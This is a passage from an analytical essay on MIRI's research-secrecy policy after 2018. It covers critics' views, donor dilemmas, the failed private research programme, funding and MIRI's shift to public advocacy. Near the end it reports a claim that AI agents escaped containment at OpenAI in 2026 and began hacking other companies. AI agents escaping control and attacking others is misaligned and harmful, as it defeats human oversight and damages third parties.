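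Taylor also wrote that she was discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed. She was told that a serious conversation on the subject would make AI arrive sooner. Discouraging such a post goes much further than withholding new algorithms, and it would have kept outsiders from examining one of the main assumptions behind MIRI's strategy.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt she had misunderstood him in some of the conversations she described. The example he gave in detail was about a plan for using AGI, not the rules on secrecy. He said Taylor had taken "we" to mean MIRI when he meant humanity, and that he had less confidence in the plan than her account suggested.

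Other readers disagreed about whether the rule made sense. One called it "nuts", because people who understand the alignment problem should be able to talk to each other without permission. Another answered that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need to know, which limits the damage when someone makes a mistake. A third suggested setting up such rules early, since it may be too late once an organisation has a dangerous secret. But one critic said the rule mainly concealed who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AGI.

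If Taylor's account is accurate, secrecy in 2017 also cut researchers off from each other. That works against the benefit MIRI reported from its retreats, where people could share ideas freely within the group. Hers is one person's account, written four years later, and it covers only the period before the 2018 policy. But Abram Demski, who stayed at MIRI for several more years, also had reservations. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he accepted that some research should be private or even highly secretive, but wrote that his time at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work.

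### The effort of explaining unfinished ideas

Soares thought that explaining early ideas took up research time and helped few people. He compared MIRI's current work to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell had turned them into equations. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the research. He also knew of no academic AI venue where researchers could report only that they had become less confused about something.

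Pace's experience supports him. Pace wrote in 2019 that he had spent a lot of time trying to understand MIRI's earlier work, mostly without success, until Demski and Scott Garrabrant explained it more clearly. He also remembered that hardly anyone read or built on the many formal papers MIRI had written for a conference in Puerto Rico.

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion because they feel pressed for time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they cannot spend time writing.

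But MIRI itself described benefits from writing. In 2017, it judged that the value of writing and of the resulting papers would often outweigh the time they took. In the 2018 post, Soares acknowledged that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. A year later, MIRI reported that producing *Risks from Learned Optimization* had significantly clarified its thinking.

Donald Hobson, another commenter under Bensinger's post, thought Soares had overlooked future recruits. Many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet, and they could prepare by reading what MIRI released. Hobson suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would use them even without a formal paper. Although the effort of writing is a good reason not to polish every result for publication, posting finished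 notes would take little time, so effort is a poor reason to keep them confidential.

### Keeping options open

Publication cannot be undone, so keeping a result private gives MIRI time to decide whether to release it. Soares expected that in a few years MIRI would know better which ideas to develop further and who should see them. It could then release a result to everyone, to other closed safety groups, or only to groups that put security and the common good first.

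He acknowledged that the later MIRI releases an idea, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely someone is to spend time discovering it independently. One reader, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI agents do, said it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights, but still understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

Duplicating work can be useful. John Maxwell noted that NASA has given the same specification to three independent teams because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Independent alignment teams might catch each other's errors in the same way, but only if they eventually compare their work.

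The value of waiting also depends on whether MIRI returns to old results and decides what to do with them. Larks suspected that people had forgotten the result from 2010. Publishing failed ideas could save other researchers from repeating them, but MIRI was unlikely to see a specific safety benefit in doing so. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* includes the complaint that, in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI has tried or how it turned out.

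### The costs MIRI expected

In the 2018 post, MIRI listed five ways in which the policy would make its work harder:

1. It would have fewer chances to attract new researchers and to find out through joint projects who worked well together.
2. It would do less to speed up the progress of researchers elsewhere.
3. It would receive fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside researchers.
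4. It would find it harder to raise money, because donors could see less of what they were paying for.
5. It would have to bear the social and practical costs of keeping secrets.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He planned to offset some of the recruiting difficulty and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other three drawbacks "in full". He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably overall.

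This judgement is difficult to check, because the policy reduced the outside feedback that might have shown it to be wrong. MIRI would notice if donations or applications fell, but it would be much less likely to notice a mistake that an outside reader could have found if the result had been published.

### Larks's dilemma

The loss of information was an immediate problem for donors. Larks wrote in 2018 that MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and found this "very awkward to deal with". If donors fund research they cannot see, dishonest people can take their money by claiming to do important secret work, but refusing to fund it rewards researchers for revealing ideas that may be dangerous.

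Larks accepted that safety research might sometimes require secrecy, but listed less flattering reasons why a group might publish nothing. It might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets, or want to hide bad behaviour. Larks considered several ways out:

- **Trust in the researchers.** People of impeccable morals, whose moral code donors understood and trusted, could do the secret work. Larks did not think that MIRI or many other organisations met this standard.
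- **Donors with access.** Major donors could read the private research and tell smaller donors whether it deserved support. If MIRI was doing this, Larks did not know about it.
- **Leaks.** Donors could hope that employees would reveal wrongdoing while still protecting dangerous ideas.

Giving major donors access is the most practical of these, because it lets someone examine the research without making it public. It works only if those donors can judge the work and smaller donors trust them.

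Larks repeated the concern in 2019. Kosoy, who noted that MIRI funded her research, replied that secrecy need not disqualify an organisation. She thought donors could fairly judge a group by its public output, whether or not it had also done private work. Judging groups this way protects donors from paying for empty claims. But it doesn't resolve the second half of the dilemma, because a group that does most of its work in private then gets little credit and has a reason to publish more than it thinks safe.

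Pace was not worried that MIRI would abuse its secrecy. He doubted that outsiders had checked its work much more closely when it was public. The few who engaged with it, such as Paul Christiano, had mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. When someone pointed out that Open Philanthropy had evaluated the research, Pace agreed and said this was one reason he wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

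Pace and Larks also disagreed about how to interpret Soares's report that MIRI's progress in 2019 was slower than expected. Pace took it as a sign of honesty, but Larks gave it little weight because organisations differ in how optimistically they describe themselves. Pace admitted that he relied heavily on such reports. Without them, he feared he might plan around MIRI's work for about five years before learning that its researchers had increasingly come to see the work as doomed.

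## What became of the research, the funding and the strategy

MIRI reported on its new research directions about once a year, always in general terms. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on them "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but also significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019, Soares told MIRI's donors that the year's progress had been slower than expected. He felt less confused every week, and gave the order-theory discovery as an example. But he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own thinking. He had expected more exciting results by then, but still thought they would come reasonably soon.

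The following December, MIRI (2020) published a much bleaker assessment. Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project was an attempt to find practical foundations for an alignable AI without relying on gradient descent.

MIRI had never published milestones for the programme. Its reports for 2018 and 2019 relied on the researchers' own sense of their progress, and a researcher can feel steadily less confused without coming close to a usable result. Soares's disappointment in 2019 was a warning, but donors had no way to tell how serious it was.

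### What MIRI meant by failure

Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Another team might succeed with the same ideas if the work had been done badly, and a very hard problem would need more time or more people, but a flawed theory would be a reason to drop the approach. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without seeing the work.

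Time pressure also played a part, because Soares felt the project was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment seemed. He argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline, so they should abandon a project that is going too slowly and look for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. A programme that produced genuine understanding too slowly would fail by this standard.

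Many of the staff, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong. Some researchers stayed to try, some moved to other experiments, and some left MIRI. MIRI did not become more optimistic about other groups' approaches.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, wrote in the comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025) that one large and speculative research push was "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant a later effort than the one Soares wrote off.

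The statement of failure did not cover Agent Foundations, MIRI's older mathematical research. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others continued that work. The team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Sabien thought the research had been a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency.

### Hiring and spending

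MIRI came close to its goal of adding about ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, although Soares had expected the privacy policy to make recruiting harder. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight, one of them on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February. That would bring the research team to 20.

MIRI worked hard to attract these recruits. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists, paying all their expenses, and hosted nine research interns. Its summer fellowship drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. These applications came before MIRI announced its general policy of privacy, so they are weak evidence of the policy's effect. The hiring record suggests that MIRI could offset much of the difficulty by spending money and effort on recruitment.

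In December 2019, MIRI planned to add around ten researchers by the end of 2021. A year later it was losing staff, which it attributed to the change in research direction rather than a lack of applicants.

Spending rose with the size of the team. MIRI estimated its 2017 spending at $1.9 million and later corrected this to $2.1 million. In December 2020, it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because it had moved staff to more rural areas during the pandemic. MIRI (2025) put its 2020 spending at $7.7 million, the highest for any year from 2019 to 2024.

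| Year | Spending | Raised in the year-end fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | $2.5 million |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $947,000 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | $601,000 |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | no fundraiser |

### Whether secrecy cost MIRI donations

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser fell short of its $1 million target. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI listed eight factors that might have contributed to the shortfall, including its privacy policy. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or had too little published research to judge MIRI by. Soares and Larks had both predicted this problem.

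Some donors gave a different reason: they were waiting for the price of the cryptocurrency ether to recover. MIRI also mentioned changes in US tax law, fewer donation-matching schemes, and supporters who had left high-earning careers to work on the world's problems directly. Other donors may have thought that MIRI had grown enough for extra money to matter less. In previous years, MIRI had also encouraged people to give early, which may have reduced later donations. Chance also played a part, since a fundraiser's success usually depended on one to four large donors, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI did not know how much each factor had contributed.

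Very high cryptocurrency prices in December 2017 probably explain part of the fall from that year. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions in 2017 but only 23% in 2018. Year-end fundraisers also brought in only part of MIRI's income, and in the whole of 2018 it raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than in 2017.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports an award of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750. For both grants, it said that it saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Neither explanation mentions a review of the private research.

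MIRI's income came to depend much more on one funder. Open Philanthropy provided just over a quarter of it in 2018, but more than two-thirds of what MIRI had received in 2020 by its December statement. Secrecy may have put off smaller donors more than a large funder that could ask questions in private. The shift could also have occurred because cryptocurrency donors had less to give while Open Philanthropy was expanding its grants. Separating these explanations would require comparing MIRI with a similar organisation that had published its work over the same years, and there was none.

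### What MIRI published

Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in 2018 on Agent Foundations and related work, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. He later graded the results:

| Research area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
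| Other | 2 | 2 |

More of MIRI's research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so the grades measure only what it released. Under the policy, MIRI could not tell what it would disclose in 2019, so it made no predictions for that year, which ended one of the few public checks on its progress.

The main publication of 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, in which Garrabrant and Demski presented the Agent Foundations problems as parts of one unsolved question, how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its own environment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* followed in 2019. That year, *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein, and Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar argued for more research on alignment methods that do not require an AI system to model humans.

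MIRI considered two new mathematical frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation, whereas most models of an agent assume the boundary is fixed. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Hubinger published an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them quite unlike MIRI's own approach.

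Soares's promised paper on the tiling agents problem apparently never came out. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) described several of its published results as relatively small compared with this paper, and it still called the paper forthcoming in its review of that year. The paper is not among MIRI's main write-ups for 2019 or 2020. MIRI does not seem to have published a technical account of the new research directions either. Its most informative description of them is still Soares's remark in 2020 about foundations that did not rely on gradient descent.

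### From research to public communication

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan but found none it considered promising enough to replace the old one. In late 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". During those two years, MIRI gave some support to Agent Foundations and to what remained of the 2017 programme, talked with other researchers, and wrote up many of its background views. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

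In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI (2024) announced the change the following January, under its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology much better. It planned to continue some alignment research but had less hope that this would succeed in time.

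MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost confidence that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough, and it had been surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took the danger. A *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it rated every other plan it knew of as worse.

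This reversed the choice MIRI made in 2018, when it left outreach to others because it saw research as its comparative advantage. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, used the same argument against the new strategy. She agreed that MIRI could help with communication in the short term, but thought research was still its greater advantage in the long term. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards and to persuade government advisers and AI companies.

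The new strategy also departed from MIRI's 2017 scenario, in which an aligned AGI with limited capabilities would help to end the acute risk. Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the people made smarter that way. In 2017, MIRI had expected AGI to arrive before any such alternative. A government-enforced halt could allow enhancement to come first.

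One reader of the announcement thought MIRI had given up on research too easily. In the reader's view, perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader thought a solution within ten years was possible, because scientific problems often seem hopeless until someone finds the right concepts, as Einstein did with relativity. This is a fair objection to treating one failed programme as evidence that alignment is impossible. But MIRI's case rested more on how little time was left, and a breakthrough within ten years could still come too late.

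### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. At the end of 2025, MIRI was still supporting a small amount of alignment research.

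MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its first since 2019. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individual supporters gave $1.8 million, three times as much as in 2019, and more than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. Matching money added $1.6 million, bringing the total to $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI now had a bestseller and other public work to show donors, but AI had also become much more prominent, so this success does not prove that secrecy caused the earlier shortfall.

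Larks's complaint about judging MIRI from outside persisted. A reader of the 2025 appeal asked for a list of recent projects and their costs, and suggested that MIRI could at least report the hours spent on any it considered too dangerous to describe. Sabien replied that people overestimated how much of MIRI's reticence came from fear of speeding up AI. He thought MIRI mainly wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail, and that donors who wanted a clearly defined product should give it less money.

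MIRI's public work expanded in 2026. Explaining its ideas to strangers, which it had treated as a distraction in 2018, was now a large part of its job. It introduced a channel for news and analysis about AI in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), and prepared six papers on technical governance for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. In November, it launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with a film intended for cinemas. rcc complained in a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform* (2026), that the film neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous.

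### Timelines after 2018

Over this period, MIRI came to expect AGI much sooner. In 2017, its researchers thought there was a good chance that AGI would not arrive before 2035. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years. *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of MIRI's position, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says MIRI would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

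Under the median forecast, the new research directions had about fifteen years from 2017 to produce something useful, and MIRI's later statement implied far fewer. If either is right, Soares's worry in 2020 about the deadline was justified. MIRI would have had to find an alternative to gradient descent, make it practical, and persuade the leading companies to use it before they reached AGI with their existing methods.

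### What the success of gradient descent means for the 2018 bet

MIRI had expected AGI to resemble the machine learning of the time, and it did not bet that gradient descent would stop working. Its expectation has held up well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that in 2025 could automate hours of programming work, and an Anthropic model that by March 2026 had reached the hacking ability of a nation state. Gradient descent produced these systems.

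The weak part of the bet was the hope that an alternative would arrive in time and developers would adopt it. Each success of gradient descent made a more transparent but less efficient method less attractive to competing companies, and MIRI had already had some warning of this from AlphaGo.

People still disagree about what the success of these systems means for MIRI's view of the danger. A critic in the 2025 fundraiser discussion quoted a book review by Clara Collier, who argued that current AI systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking. Sabien answered that MIRI's case had never depended on how developers would build AGI, and that systems nobody fully understands are even harder to align. The 2018 post supports him about the danger. But the method of building AGI mattered a great deal to MIRI's research, since MIRI put its main effort for three years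 into finding a different one.

Recent incidents partly support MIRI's worry about control. Yudkowsky and colleagues reported that AI agents escaped containment inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and had begun hacking other companies by July. These events show that developers could not reliably contain the systems they had trained. They are not evidence that MIRI's alternative would have been safer, because nobody outside MIRI knows what it was.

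MIRI's fear of speeding up capabilities looks less well founded in hindsight, because AI advanced very quickly without the ideas it withheld. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some MIRI staff found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic advances. If they were right, a lack of theoretical insight was not holding AI companies back, and publishing MIRI's results would probably have made little difference. Although the programme failed, some of its private ideas might still have helped companies improve their existing systems. But as Soares had accepted, the ideas would have little time to help if AGI was close, and by 2024 MIRI thought it might be.
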